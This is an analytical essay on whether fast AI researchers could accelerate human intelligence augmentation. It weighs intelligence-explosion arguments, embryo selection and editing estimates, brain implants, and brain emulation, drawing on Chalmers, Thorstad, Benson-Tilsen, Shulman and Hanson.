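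A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks made a parallel argument about teaching. If we trained a superteacher who surpassed every existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better teachers, since training teachers is a form of teaching. There would then "unquestionably be a 'teaching explosion'". Chalmers thought it far from clear that we could train such a superteacher. He also doubted that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better, and suspected that brain capacity would eventually limit the gains.

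The parallel is particularly awkward for augmentation because education is one of its methods, and one of the few in which the improved people carry on the work. Teachers have trained other teachers for centuries without causing an intelligence explosion. A defender of the original argument can reply that a teacher has to work with the pupil's existing brain, whereas an AI designer can change the whole system. A geneticist or surgeon might also escape part of the teacher's limit, but would still start from a human brain.

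Thorstad criticises the evidence for the proportionality thesis more directly. Chalmers's evidence was that a small difference in ability between Turing and an average person had led to the computer. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. It can't show that gains will continue through many rounds of improvement.

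Thorstad also thinks that the example confuses intelligence with the ability to design. In his view, many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer. Chalmers could avoid the confusion by talking only about design ability. But Thorstad argues that the difference between Turing and an average person would then no longer look small, and that it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything at all. Today's AI systems can design things, since they help write the software for their successors, so the last point is a weaker objection to the thesis now than it was in Turing's time.

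Thorstad has broader reasons for doubting that any such loop would last. He considers continued explosive growth an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth often stops. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that it would instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad also points to physical limits on computer chips and bottlenecks, where one slow step holds up everything else.

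Thorstad's medical example is more relevant to augmentation. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s the figure was less than one. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easiest to catch go first. He expects AI researchers to have the same problem, because a better angler still fishes in the same pond. This is a convincing reason to expect research to get harder. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that progress can still accelerate if the supply of researchers grows quickly enough to outweigh the added difficulty.

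Finally, Thorstad argues that performance grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs, and found that exponential growth in computing power had led to only linear gains in each field. Thorstad notes that if intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years.

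The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they look, because they use the Elo scale, where steady growth in points means exponential growth in the odds of beating a given opponent. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he asks defenders of the thesis to specify a measure and then show that gains on it continue.

The proportionality thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence. But even if it were proved, it would not establish premise 4 where AIs study human brains. The thesis is about what happens when designers become more intelligent, and in that case the people who become more intelligent are not the main designers.

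### Why intelligent people stay as they are

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in Econlib (2013) that existing minds are evidence against the loop. Adults with high IQs typically don't become more intelligent as they get older, and even those who devote their lives to studying intelligence don't seem to. "If they can't do it, who can?" he asked. He added that self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off, so he would expect each gain to be smaller than the last.

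A reader who signed as "Carl" replied in the comments on Econlib. He was probably Carl Shulman, who had written guest posts for the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. He pointed out that intelligent people can't yet alter their own genes for intelligence, whereas programmers can already rewrite software. Intelligent people do use the methods they have. They are more likely to choose intelligent partners or egg and sperm donors, and to protect their children from lead poisoning and iodine deficiency, and they keep improving their skills.

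Carl agreed that growth eventually levels off, but he noted that technologies such as nuclear weapons and interplanetary spacecraft often level off far beyond anything in the biological world. He expected the limits on intelligence to lie well above the human range, since a brain with ten times as many neurons would already be far outside the variation among people.

One reply from other Econlib readers was that people do make themselves more intelligent, by using pencils, computers and better organisations. Another was that people can't, because they have no powerful way to change their brains, while an AI could edit its own code. The disagreement is partly about whether tools count as intelligence. If they do, Caplan's observation is false, but the growth he overlooked is the slow, shared kind that followed Engelbart's project. Otherwise, his observation is true but has little bearing on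 minds that can edit themselves.

A program that can edit itself can still stop improving. In the 1980s the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, which solved problems with rules of thumb and could revise both those rules and the rules it used to revise them. It became champion of the war game Traveller without having played a human before. Yudkowsky thought its self-improvement loop was more closed than any before it. Yet Eurisko's improvements led to too few new ones, and it stopped making progress even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky blamed a lack of insight, the abstract knowledge people use to decide where to look.

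So Caplan's evidence leaves the AI route open without showing that it will work. It is more of a problem for augmentation. Researchers on intelligence have had strong motives to make themselves more intelligent and more relevant knowledge than anyone else, yet they have not found methods for doing it. AIs might find them, but a method that works for AIs may be no use to people. Yudkowsky expected a huge barrier to applying AIs' improvements to human brains, even if AIs traded those improvements with one another.

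### When the person is the slowest part

People who work with AI assistants are the closest thing today to the augmented problem-solvers that Engelbart wanted. Premise 4 requires that a person and an AI do better together than either would alone. If the AI did at least as well alone, making the person more intelligent would not improve the research.

People still do much of the work. They made most of the decisions about what to do in the sessions Anthropic studied, and many of the scientists Codreanu and colleagues surveyed spent time checking the AI's output. Neither finding shows how much people improved the results. They may be catching serious errors or only adding a delay.

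As the AI gets faster, the person's part takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a project needs nine days of work that an AI can take over and one day of human judgement. With an AI that works ten times as fast as the person, the project takes 1.9 days, and judgement accounts for just over half of that. With an AI that works 1,000 times as fast, it takes 1.009 days, almost all of it judgement. The person then limits the project's speed, as a slow experiment would.

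At first, this makes augmentation more valuable. Without the AI, a person who could judge twice as fast would shorten the ten-day project by only half a day. With the fastest AI, the same enhancement would cut the time from 1.009 days to 0.509, nearly doubling how much the person and the AI could get done together. Better tools can therefore make augmenting people more useful, as Engelbart hoped, as long as the research needs human judgement.

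But the same delay gives people a strong reason to hand the judgement over to the AI. If the AI could do that part equally well and 1,000 times faster, the whole project would take less than 15 minutes. Removing the person would make the work about a hundred times faster, compared with only twice as fast if the person were enhanced. The largest gain comes from automating the last human step. Yudkowsky made the general point that automating one step brings only a marginal improvement while people still control many of the others.

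The AIs in premise 1 think as well as a capable person, so they could make most of these judgements themselves. Laws might still require a person to approve an experiment, or people might want to keep control of the research for safety. In those cases, an enhanced person who could understand the AIs' work more quickly would speed up the research. This feedback would be useful, but its strength would depend on how many of the judgements people chose to keep making themselves.

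Premise 4 is most likely to be true if augmentation takes some people well beyond the human range. The AIs would think faster than ordinary humans but no better, so such a person might have ideas that the AIs would miss however long they worked. One good idea about where to look could redirect thousands of years of AI thinking. The person would still be very slow by comparison, since an AI running 1,000 times faster does nearly three years of thinking in a day. The enhancement would also have to come before the AIs had improved themselves to the same level, because after that they could have the ideas too.

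## Improving the living brain with fast AI researchers

Only some method of changing living brains could produce a person whose ideas the AIs could not match. Premise 2 is that a lack of thinking is the main obstacle to such methods, and premise 3 is that research can find large gains. One reason to doubt premise 3 is that evolution has already had a very long time to find them.

### The objection from evolution

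If a simple change made human brains better without drawbacks, natural selection would probably have spread it already. Writers on enhancement call this Algernon's law, after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon", whose surgically raised intelligence does not last. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen (2024) stated the law as a rule that if evolution could have made a change to the human brain but didn't, the change is neutral or harmful to fitness, meaning success in leaving descendants. A change that raises intelligence must therefore either have a drawback or be one that evolution could not have made. The mice with extra copies of the NR2B gene learned better but felt more pain, which is a possible example of such a drawback.

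In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned the objection into a test of whether someone proposing an enhancement can explain why people haven't already evolved it. They thought some proposals would pass.

One possible explanation is that conditions have changed. The brain makes up 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, and in newborns the share is about 60%. A brain that used more energy was dangerous when food was scarce, but most people in rich countries could now easily eat a little more. The birth canal also used to limit the size of a baby's head, and caesarean sections have relaxed that limit. A treatment that slightly prolonged brain growth might therefore be safe for us even if it would have harmed our ancestors. The gain would probably be modest, though. Bostrom and Sandberg give a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability,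 so a brain one standard deviation larger than average goes with about 5 extra IQ points, and size may not cause all of that difference.

Our goals also differ from those of natural selection, which favours surviving descendants. We might accept lower fertility in exchange for more intelligence. And we have materials that evolution lacked, such as metal wires and radios. Bostrom and Sandberg advised caution about the last point, because evolution has often achieved with primitive means what engineers still can't do with the best technology.

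Benson-Tilsen adds that a laboratory can select much more strongly than nature does. Natural selection removes a limited number of harmful mutations in each generation, so people still carry many that do a little damage and bring no hidden benefit. Algernon's law is therefore a good reason to doubt that a single gene or pill could make everyone much more intelligent, but a weaker objection to methods that combine the better versions of thousands of genes, since each of those versions is already found in healthy people.

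### Choosing among embryos

The simplest such method is already on sale. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A laboratory takes a few cells from each, reads the DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small statistical effects of many genetic variants. The parents then have the embryo with the highest score implanted. Nobody changes any DNA, so the child is one the couple could have had anyway.

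Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much embryo selection could raise IQ. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), which summarises their simulation, they assumed a standard deviation (SD) of 7.5 IQ points among siblings. With a population SD of 15, this figure follows if the relevant genes account for half of the variance in intelligence and siblings show half of that genetic variance (15 × √(½ × ½) = 7.5). The best of ten random draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 SDs above the mean, so the best of ten embryos would average about 11.5 points more than one picked at random.

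That calculation assumes a perfect score. With an imperfect one:

expected gain = *i* × *r* × *s*

Here *i* is the best embryo's lead in SDs, *r* is the correlation between score and ability among siblings, and *s* is the SD of ability among siblings. If the variance among siblings is half that of the whole population, *s* is about 10.6 points.

The correlation has to be measured among siblings because embryos from one couple are siblings. As *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains, a score tested on unrelated people may partly pick out families or ethnic groups that did well for social reasons. *Genetic associations between non-cognitive skills and academic achievement over development* found that a score for cognitive ability predicted school achievement more than a third less strongly within families than across the population.

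One of the strongest claims for such a score in late 2026 comes from the New York company Nucleus Genomics. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that the company tested its new score on about 40,000 siblings and found that it explained about 19% of the variance in ability between them. The correlation is therefore about 0.44 (the square root of 0.19), and the spread of predicted values is 4.6 points instead of 7.5.

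| Embryos | Best embryo's lead (SDs) | Gain if the score were perfect | Gain with Nucleus's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 2.6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 points | 5.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 7.1 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points | 11.6 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 points | 15.0 points |

Nucleus gives the same estimates, a gain of about 5 points with five embryos and 7 with ten. MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026) points out that the 14 points Nucleus advertises is instead the expected gap (14.3 points) between the highest and lowest predictions among ten embryos.

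Scores have improved quickly since 2019, when Karavani, Zuk and colleagues expected the best embryo to be only about 2.5 points above average. But there are reasons to doubt the newest figures. Nucleus measured intelligence with a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning, and reached 19% only after adjusting for that test's unreliability. All the siblings had European ancestry. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* had estimated that even the best score built from common variants would explain 14% of the variance within families, for a gain of 6 points from ten embryos. The adjustment may account for the difference between 19% and 14%. For comparison with the 6-point gain, the essay reports that when one person takes an IQ test twice within 30 days, the two results differ by 8 points on average.

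Even if the 19% figure is right, a single family can't rely on the result. Given two embryos, the score would pick the one with more potential about 64% of the time. About one in four children chosen by score from ten embryos would still be less intelligent than the average of their possible siblings. The American advertising industry's watchdog therefore had good reason to recommend, in September 2026, that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify the most intelligent embryo. The company said it would appeal.

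The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) opposes using polygenic scores to choose nonmedical traits, but customers can still buy the scores. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* describes one patient who paid Nucleus about $10,000, mainly in the hope of having a healthy baby.

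Fast AIs could do little to enlarge these gains. Their most obvious contribution would be a better genetic score, but even a perfect one would raise the gain from choosing among ten embryos from about 7 points to 11.5. The limit is about 14 if genes explain 70% of the variation in intelligence, as Benson-Tilsen believes. To perfect the score, the AIs would also need data from more people who have both given DNA and taken good tests, and collecting those data takes time. Adding embryos soon stops helping much, since a couple would need about a thousand to double the gain from ten.

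AIs couldn't shorten childhood either. The first children chosen with Nucleus's September 2026 score can't be born before mid-2027, and will turn 18 in 2045. If every family used the method and each 25-year generation gained 7 points, average intelligence would rise by 2.8 points a decade, the same as the old rate of the Flynn effect. Shulman and Bostrom similarly expected selection alone to have a significant but probably not drastic effect over fifty years.

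### Selecting repeatedly in the laboratory

The effect would be much larger if several generations of selection could happen before anyone was born. *Iterated embryo selection* traces the present form of this idea to Shulman in 2009. Scientists would choose the best-scoring embryos and turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs. They would then combine these into new embryos and choose again. Shulman and Bostrom thought the new sperm and eggs might mature in six months or less.

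At that speed, ten rounds would take about five years, whereas ten human generations take about 250. If each round added 7 points, the total would be 70, and with a perfect score it would be 115. The real total would be smaller, because selection uses up genetic variation and the score becomes less reliable as the embryos become less like the people it was based on. A social drawback is that avoiding inbreeding requires many donors, so the child would be less closely related to the couple who raise it.

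Benson-Tilsen describes a variant that selects among cells rather than embryos. It relies on meiosis, the cell division that shuffles a person's genes when the body makes sperm or eggs. If scientists could trigger meiosis in cells they can keep growing, repeated selection might raise the score by more than 10 SDs in a few months, for very roughly $100,000. Benson-Tilsen assumes that each SD on the score is worth at least a third of an SD in intelligence, and so expects a gain of about 50 IQ points. With Nucleus's figure, the gain would be about 65 points.

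Both figures assume that the benefits keep adding up far beyond anything seen in people. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* found a straight-line relationship within the existing population. People whose scores were 3 SDs above average did about 1 to 2 SDs better on cognitive and educational outcomes in adulthood. Nobody has a score 10 SDs above average, so it is unknown whether the relationship holds that far out. Variants that are harmless separately might also cause problems in combination, in which case Algernon's law would apply after all.

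Benson-Tilsen considers the main bottleneck to be reproducing in the laboratory the chemical marks that sperm and eggs acquire on their DNA as they mature in the body. These marks help switch genes on and off, and an embryo develops properly only if they are in the right state. City News Service's *Super babies?* reports that the start-up Conception is trying to turn blood cells into human eggs, and describes such work as early-stage research.

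Premise 2 is most plausible here. Scientists can grow many dishes of cells at once, and often learn within weeks whether a new recipe has worked. AIs could combine findings from thousands of papers and choose more informative experiments. Suppose human scientists would need 30 years to solve the problem and AIs would need three. Either way, selection would take another five years and growing up another 20. Making the research ten times faster would therefore produce the first enhanced adults only about twice as soon, after 28 years instead of 55.

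Safety checks could take up some of the time saved. A cautious regulator might let a few children be born and wait until they were ten before allowing more. The AIs could analyse the children's health records in minutes, but collecting those records would still take ten years.

### Editing embryos

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, or of the cells that produce sperm or eggs. It could add any known variant, whereas selection is limited to variants that the parents or donors already have. The change reaches every cell in the child's body and passes to later generations. The usual tool is CRISPR, a molecular system that cuts DNA at a chosen place.

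A simple model can estimate how many edits might be needed. Suppose 10,000 places in the genome affect intelligence equally, each has a better and a worse version that are equally common, and together they account for half of the variance in intelligence. Changing one of a person's two copies from the worse version to the better would then add about 0.15 IQ points. A gain of 15 points would take about 100 changes, and a gain of 7 standard deviations (105 points) about 700.

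Gene editing also requires better knowledge than embryo selection. Neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to be inherited together, so a variant linked to high test scores may have no effect itself and only sit near the one that does. This matters little in selection, because the chosen embryo usually inherits both, but editing the wrong variant would achieve nothing. If half of the edits changed the wrong variant, a 15-point gain would take about 200 edits.

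AIs could probably help a great deal in working out which variants have an effect and designing tools to change them. Making hundreds of edits without damaging the cell is a laboratory problem, and the chemical marks are also an obstacle to repeated editing. The legal obstacles may be worse. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos. He had tried to change a single gene, to protect the children from HIV, and a court later sent him to prison.

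*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a collection of resources from If Anyone Builds It, lists a 2025 proposal for making edits in repeated rounds. A company that succeeded would still have to wait for the children to grow up.

### Editing adult brains

Editing an adult's brain cells would avoid waiting for a child to grow up. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for this method is a gain of about 2 or 3 SDs, or 30 to 45 IQ points. The effect would be weaker than in an embryo because many genes that build the brain are no longer active in adults, some periods of easy learning have passed, and many cells would not receive the edits.

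The main obstacle is delivering gene-editing tools to the brain. An embryo starts as one cell, while an adult brain has tens of billions of neurons behind a skull and a barrier that keeps out many substances in the blood. The tools can also damage DNA. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby an editing treatment that scientists had designed for his rare mutation in only about six months. But the treatment corrected one gene in the liver, which is much easier to reach than the brain.

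AIs might shorten the design stage further and find better ways to carry edits into neurons. They would then need volunteers, and they would have no data from earlier adults with edited brains. A treated adult might take months or years to develop new ways of thinking. The gain would be hard to measure with repeated tests, because practice also raises scores. Doctors would also have to watch for delayed harm, such as cancer. Each trial would be much shorter than a childhood, but the AIs might need many trials in a row.

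### Implants

Brain implants offer the quickest feedback, because an engineer can change an implant's software and see within minutes whether a person performs a task differently. If electrodes could carry enough information, fast AIs might improve the software much more quickly than they could improve a set of genes.

Connecting a brain to a computer doesn't by itself make the person a better thinker. Benson-Tilsen argues that nobody knows how to write a program whose signals would help neurons with creative work. The obstacle is a lack of understanding, so premise 2 may hold here, though AIs would probably need detailed recordings from many brains before they could help.

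Benson-Tilsen sees more promise in connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, because neurons can already work together. Long-distance wiring takes up about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests it matters for thought. Artificial links between distant areas could carry signals faster and take up less space. Linking two people's brains might need far fewer connections, but it isn't clear that the pair would have better ideas than two people talking.

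The main problem with brain implants is that they provide too few connections. Benson-Tilsen estimated that they provided fewer than 10,000 in 2024, and that a major effect on problem-solving would probably require more than a million. Electrodes also killed more neurons than they recorded, so inserting a hundred times as many would be dangerous. AIs could design thinner or softer electrodes, but surgeons would have to test them in living tissue and check whether they still worked safely years later.

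### How far AI might compress biology

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI would let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He imagined AIs that do everything a biologist does, including planning experiments and directing people and machines in the laboratory.

Amodei's reasoning resembles premise 2. A small number of discoveries drive much of the progress in biology, and some come later than they could have. Scientists first saw CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. He argued that with more talent, scientists would have found such uses sooner. He accepted that cells, animals and patients take time to respond, so he expected a speedup of roughly tenfold rather than a thousandfold.

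Amodei runs a company that sells AI, which is a reason to treat his forecast with care. Later evidence supports the direction of the forecast more than its size. Codreanu and colleagues found that many of the scientists they surveyed already had a growing backlog of untested ideas. Even in Anthropic's own scenarios, physical steps limited the gain from automating everything else, and biology depends heavily on such steps. Thorstad also described a long fall in new drugs per dollar, which happened while biologists' tools improved enormously.

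Amodei also argued that clinical trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work. A treatment with a large effect can be tested on fewer patients, and this would also be true of treatments that raise intelligence. A trial needs about 70 people in each group to detect a 7-point IQ gain reliably, while a 50-point gain would be obvious from a handful. But a smaller trial in babies would take just as long, because researchers would still have to wait until the children were old enough to test.

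Amodei's forecast could be right about biology as a whole and still not apply to the most powerful methods of augmentation, because their results take much longer to appear. A cancer drug may shrink a tumour within weeks, but ten years after powerful AI arrived, the oldest children born from any new genetic method would be under ten.

### What could stand in for trials on people

AIs could avoid some of this waiting if they had a substitute for human trials. Scientists can already grow small pieces of brain tissue from stem cells. AIs could use this tissue to test whether an edit kills neurons, whether an editing tool cuts DNA in the wrong place or whether an electrode damages the cells around it. Catching these safety problems in a dish would prevent many failed trials. But AIs couldn't use the tissue to test whether a person would become better at physics, because it has no language, childhood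 or problems to solve.

Animal tests can reveal tumours or seizures, but we can learn little about human reasoning from a mouse that finds its way through a maze faster.

The best substitute for a long trial is information about people who are already alive. Benson-Tilsen calls them "seven billion natural experiments" because they each have a different set of genes and have already grown up. Polygenic scores use this information, so they can rank embryos without a twenty-year trial. With better data and analysis, AIs could also check whether variants linked to intelligence are linked to illness.

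Even this information can be hard to interpret. *Science fictions* describes a study in which the effects of children's own genes on their intelligence had a correlation of about −0.59 with genetic effects that seemed to come through their parents. Taken literally, this would mean that many variants raise a child's intelligence when the child has them but lower it when the parents do. The essay suggests that hidden errors in the data are a more likely explanation. More thinking might resolve this, but the records cover only existing human variation, so they can't be used to directly check a genome far outside that range.

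A computer simulation could in principle go further. AIs could change a simulated brain, run it faster than a real one and give it problems to solve. But Benson-Tilsen notes that scientists know something about what happens in a neuron within a second but little about changes that take more than five seconds, and thinking depends on these slower changes. To show whether a change would improve a person's reasoning, a simulation would have to do the reasoning itself, so the AIs would need to emulate a brain before they could test improvements on it.

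### The ceiling

Benson-Tilsen hopes to create many people who are 7 SDs above average in cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of 205, so that they can solve the philosophical problems of making AI safe. About one person in a trillion would reach this level by chance, and only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so probably no one ever has. Benson-Tilsen sees going beyond 7 SDs as an unnecessary risk.

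With Nucleus's correlation, reaching 7 SDs would take a genetic score about 16 SDs above average. There may be enough variation for that. In the simple model with 10,000 places in the genome, someone with the better version at every place would be 1,500 points above average. That number is meaningless on an IQ scale, and the effects would surely stop adding together long before that point. But the calculation shows that a lack of known variants is unlikely to prevent the first few SDs of improvement.

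Premise 3 therefore looks plausible for gains much larger than schooling or the Flynn effect has produced. A sudden gain of 50 IQ points would equal nearly 180 years of the Flynn effect at its old rate, well above AI Impacts' threshold for a large jump. At first only the treated people would have this gain, and nobody could measure it properly until about twenty years after they were born.

A person 7 SDs above average would still be far from superintelligence as Chalmers defined it, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The gap between a person and a mouse includes language, mathematics and the ability to plan years ahead. *If Anyone Builds It* expresses hope for people "one or two steps beyond Einstein", but most physicists can follow Einstein's work once someone has explained it, while a mouse can't follow any human work. Enhanced people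 would also need about two decades to grow up, and they would still think with neurons inside a skull.

Many such people working together might come closer, and could perhaps form what Bostrom called a collective superintelligence. They might then design something better than themselves, which need not be another living brain.

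## Emulated brains as a case between the two routes

A brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. An emulation of a physicist would have the physicist's memories, habits of thought and blind spots, without needing a childhood or living neurons. It would also be software, so its owners could copy it, pause it, run it faster, restore an earlier version, or change one part and see what happened.

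Writers disagree about how to classify an emulated brain. Chalmers treated emulation as one way of building AI. In the 2008 debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky later published, Yudkowsky put emulations in "the modified-human family" and expected them to resent exploitation and go insane as people do. If we classify by what the research sets out to improve, editing an emulation is augmentation while the design remains recognisably human, and it becomes AI self-design as edits replace more and more of that design.

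### From a living brain to a running copy

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the event or report that it had no memory of it.

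Researchers first record a living brain's activity with electrodes, or with microscopes that detect flashes from fluorescent molecules in active neurons. They also switch particular neurons on or off to see how others respond. To map the wiring, they then have to destroy the brain. They preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

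Programmers then turn the map into a working model. In a common simple version, each neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The map doesn't supply every number the model needs, so programmers adjust the missing ones until the model reproduces some of the recorded activity, then test it on recordings they held back. Zanichelli and colleagues also want tougher tests of whether the model responds as the real brain does when researchers disturb particular neurons, and whether it can control a body in a virtual or physical environment. A model that only predicts undisturbed activity may be doing so for the wrong reasons.

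People could also test a human emulation by talking to it. Hanson expected the first successful project to produce one that was clearly sane and cooperative. Conversation is a weaker test now than it seemed in 2008, because language models converse well without copying anybody's brain. An emulation would be more convincing if it recalled private events that the original person could confirm from records, or spent several weeks learning a new subject. Chalmers set aside the question of consciousness by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. Behaviour is enough to judge whether an emulation could do research, but not to decide how people ought to treat it.

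### Trying an edit on a copy

Suppose researchers want to know whether stronger links between two brain areas improve reasoning. They could strengthen the links in one copy of an emulation, leave another copy alone and give both the same problems. The two copies start out as the same person, so differences between people can't hide a small effect. Practice wouldn't distort the scores either, because the researchers could restore the saved version before every test. Benson-Tilsen adds that they could read everything going on inside the emulation and repeat any computation exactly. They would still need to scan several people, since an edit that helps one brain might harm another.

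If the emulation ran 1,000 times faster than a living brain, a month of practice would take 43 minutes, and 25 years of growing up and training would take nine days. Superfast AIs could speed up the hypothetical brain study only 1.7 times because it includes six years of waiting. If all that time were spent watching how a brain responds to a change, an emulated brain would shorten the wait to about two days and the whole study to less than four.

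This speed would require a great deal of computing power. The companion website to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that a human-scale model needs about ten billion billion calculations a second and one to three million gigabytes of memory. Running it 1,000 times faster would take at least 1,000 times as many calculations a second. Moving data between chips quickly enough would probably be harder still, since Zanichelli and colleagues already consider memory and the connections between chips the main hardware limits for large brains.

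Emulation also changes who benefits from a discovery. When separate AIs study living people, a success doesn't improve the AIs. If the researchers are themselves emulations, they can adopt a successful edit, make more copies of the improved version and continue their research. Premise 4 is then about as plausible as it is in Good's loop. Living people might gain much less. They couldn't use an edit that doubled the number of neurons, for example, because the extra neurons wouldn't fit in their skulls. But tests on emulations could show which smaller changes were worth trying in living brains.

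A failed edit might also harm somebody. Hanson imagined projects trying many shortcuts on emulations and checking that they stayed sane. Yudkowsky protested that this would amount to torture and murder, and Hanson replied that experimenting on a willing volunteer was not obviously unethical. But a copy that agreed to an edit might be unable to withdraw its consent afterwards. Rules to protect such copies could bring back some of the delays that emulation was supposed to remove.

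### Why a more exact copy is no cleverer

Chalmers argued that AI would soon lead to greater-than-human AI if people built the first AI by an "extendible" method, meaning one they could easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. He doubted that brain emulation was such a method. Sharper brain scans might produce less confused copies, but a perfect scan would only duplicate the original person. He compared emulation to ordinary reproduction, which also creates human-level intelligence without offering an obvious way to go beyond it.

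He thought emulations could still help indirectly. Running them on faster hardware or in large clusters might let them invent a more intelligent AI sooner than we could. People might modify the emulations to make them more intelligent, or learn enough from simulated brains to understand how thinking works. In each case, the extra intelligence has to come from something other than copying the brain.

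Faster hardware would make an emulation think faster, but not better. Modifying emulations looks more promising, but Benson-Tilsen points out that even with a complete copy of a brain, researchers would still have to work out what would make it better at thinking. Yudkowsky thought that modifying one would be difficult for anyone who was not already superhuman. However, trial and selection can work without that understanding, and emulation would make each trial much quicker. It would also let researchers try changes that are impossible in living brains, such as a far larger cortex or much faster links between distant areas.

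Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much understanding of the brain is needed to make emulations more efficient. Hanson expected projects to cut the cost of running an emulation by several orders of magnitude fairly easily. Yudkowsky answered that anyone who could make emulations a thousand times more efficient without driving them insane could also make them more intelligent. Hanson replied that the first emulations would probably include far too much detail. If so, much of the early savings could come from leaving out details that don't matter, which requires less insight than designing a better brain. Yudkowsky's argument applies more strongly to later savings.

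### How suddenly emulations would change the world

Hanson expected a fast but shared transformation. He thought dozens of groups would try once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The winner would probably lead by no more than about a year, and rivals would soon learn from leaks. The winner would start selling emulated workers when they cost less than human ones, though regulators and customers might take months or years to accept them. The economy would settle into a much faster rate of growth. The leading country might dominate the world as Britain once did, but no single project would take it over.

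Carl Shulman thought that the leader might have a better use for its emulations than selling them. Once an emulated engineer cost less to run than a human engineer cost to hire, the project could put copies of its best engineers to work on improving emulation. Computing hardware would then be the limit, instead of the supply of experts. In Shulman's model, *h* is the amount of hardware and *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run:

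researcher-years of work added each year = *h* × *e*

As the work accumulates, the software gets more efficient, so *e* rises and the same hardware can run more researchers. Shulman wrote that growth might be steady with one amount of hardware and explosive with ten times as much. In the model, ten times the hardware only makes every stage ten times faster. Whether growth keeps accelerating depends on how much each further year of work raises *e*. But a doubling that would have taken a year would take about five weeks, which might well look like an explosion to everyone else.

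For example, suppose that a thousand engineers spend ten years making emulations cheap, and a government then provides enough computers for a million emulated engineers. If the work divided perfectly among them, they could do another ten years' worth of the original team's work in less than four days. If they got in one another's way as much as in the earlier examples, with λ at 0.6, it would take about two months. They might also gain less from the work than the first team did because, as Hanson argued, people find the easy improvements first.

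Hanson objected that owning a profitable product doesn't make a company better at improving it, and that the leader would give up rental income on every emulation it kept for its own research. Shulman answered that only the leader would know how to make cheap emulations, and that selling them would risk losing the secret. They also disagreed about whether a million copies would cooperate. Hanson pointed out that twins fight and political movements split into factions. Shulman thought that a project could choose loyal people to scan, test copies exhaustively and regularly reset them to saved versions.

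The value of a year's lead depends on how fast the emulations run. At 1,000 times human speed, each could do a thousand years' work in that time. But the economist James Miller, who also took part in the debate, suspected that the first emulation would need ten seconds to do one second's thinking, so it would do only about five weeks' work in a year. Shulman's scenario is therefore most likely if emulation becomes possible late, when powerful computers are already plentiful. If the first emulations need most of the world's computers just to run slowly, rivals will have time to catch up.

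Hanson deliberately left other forms of machine intelligence out of the scenario. AI systems already do some research, so emulated engineers would no longer be the first researchers a company could copy. They would have to be better or cheaper than the AIs available at the time to cause the sudden change Shulman described.

### What researchers have mapped and simulated

Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed progress toward brain emulation in five species. They found that whole-brain wiring maps exist only for small animals and that models reproduce only a few kinds of behaviour.

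| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete for several individuals | Crawling and simple steering |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Images of the whole brain, with error-checking under way | Some eye movements and responses to moving scenes |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Parts of feeding and grooming |
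| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | Activity in patches of cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 0.00007% of the brain | No individual's behaviour; large simplified networks test the hardware |

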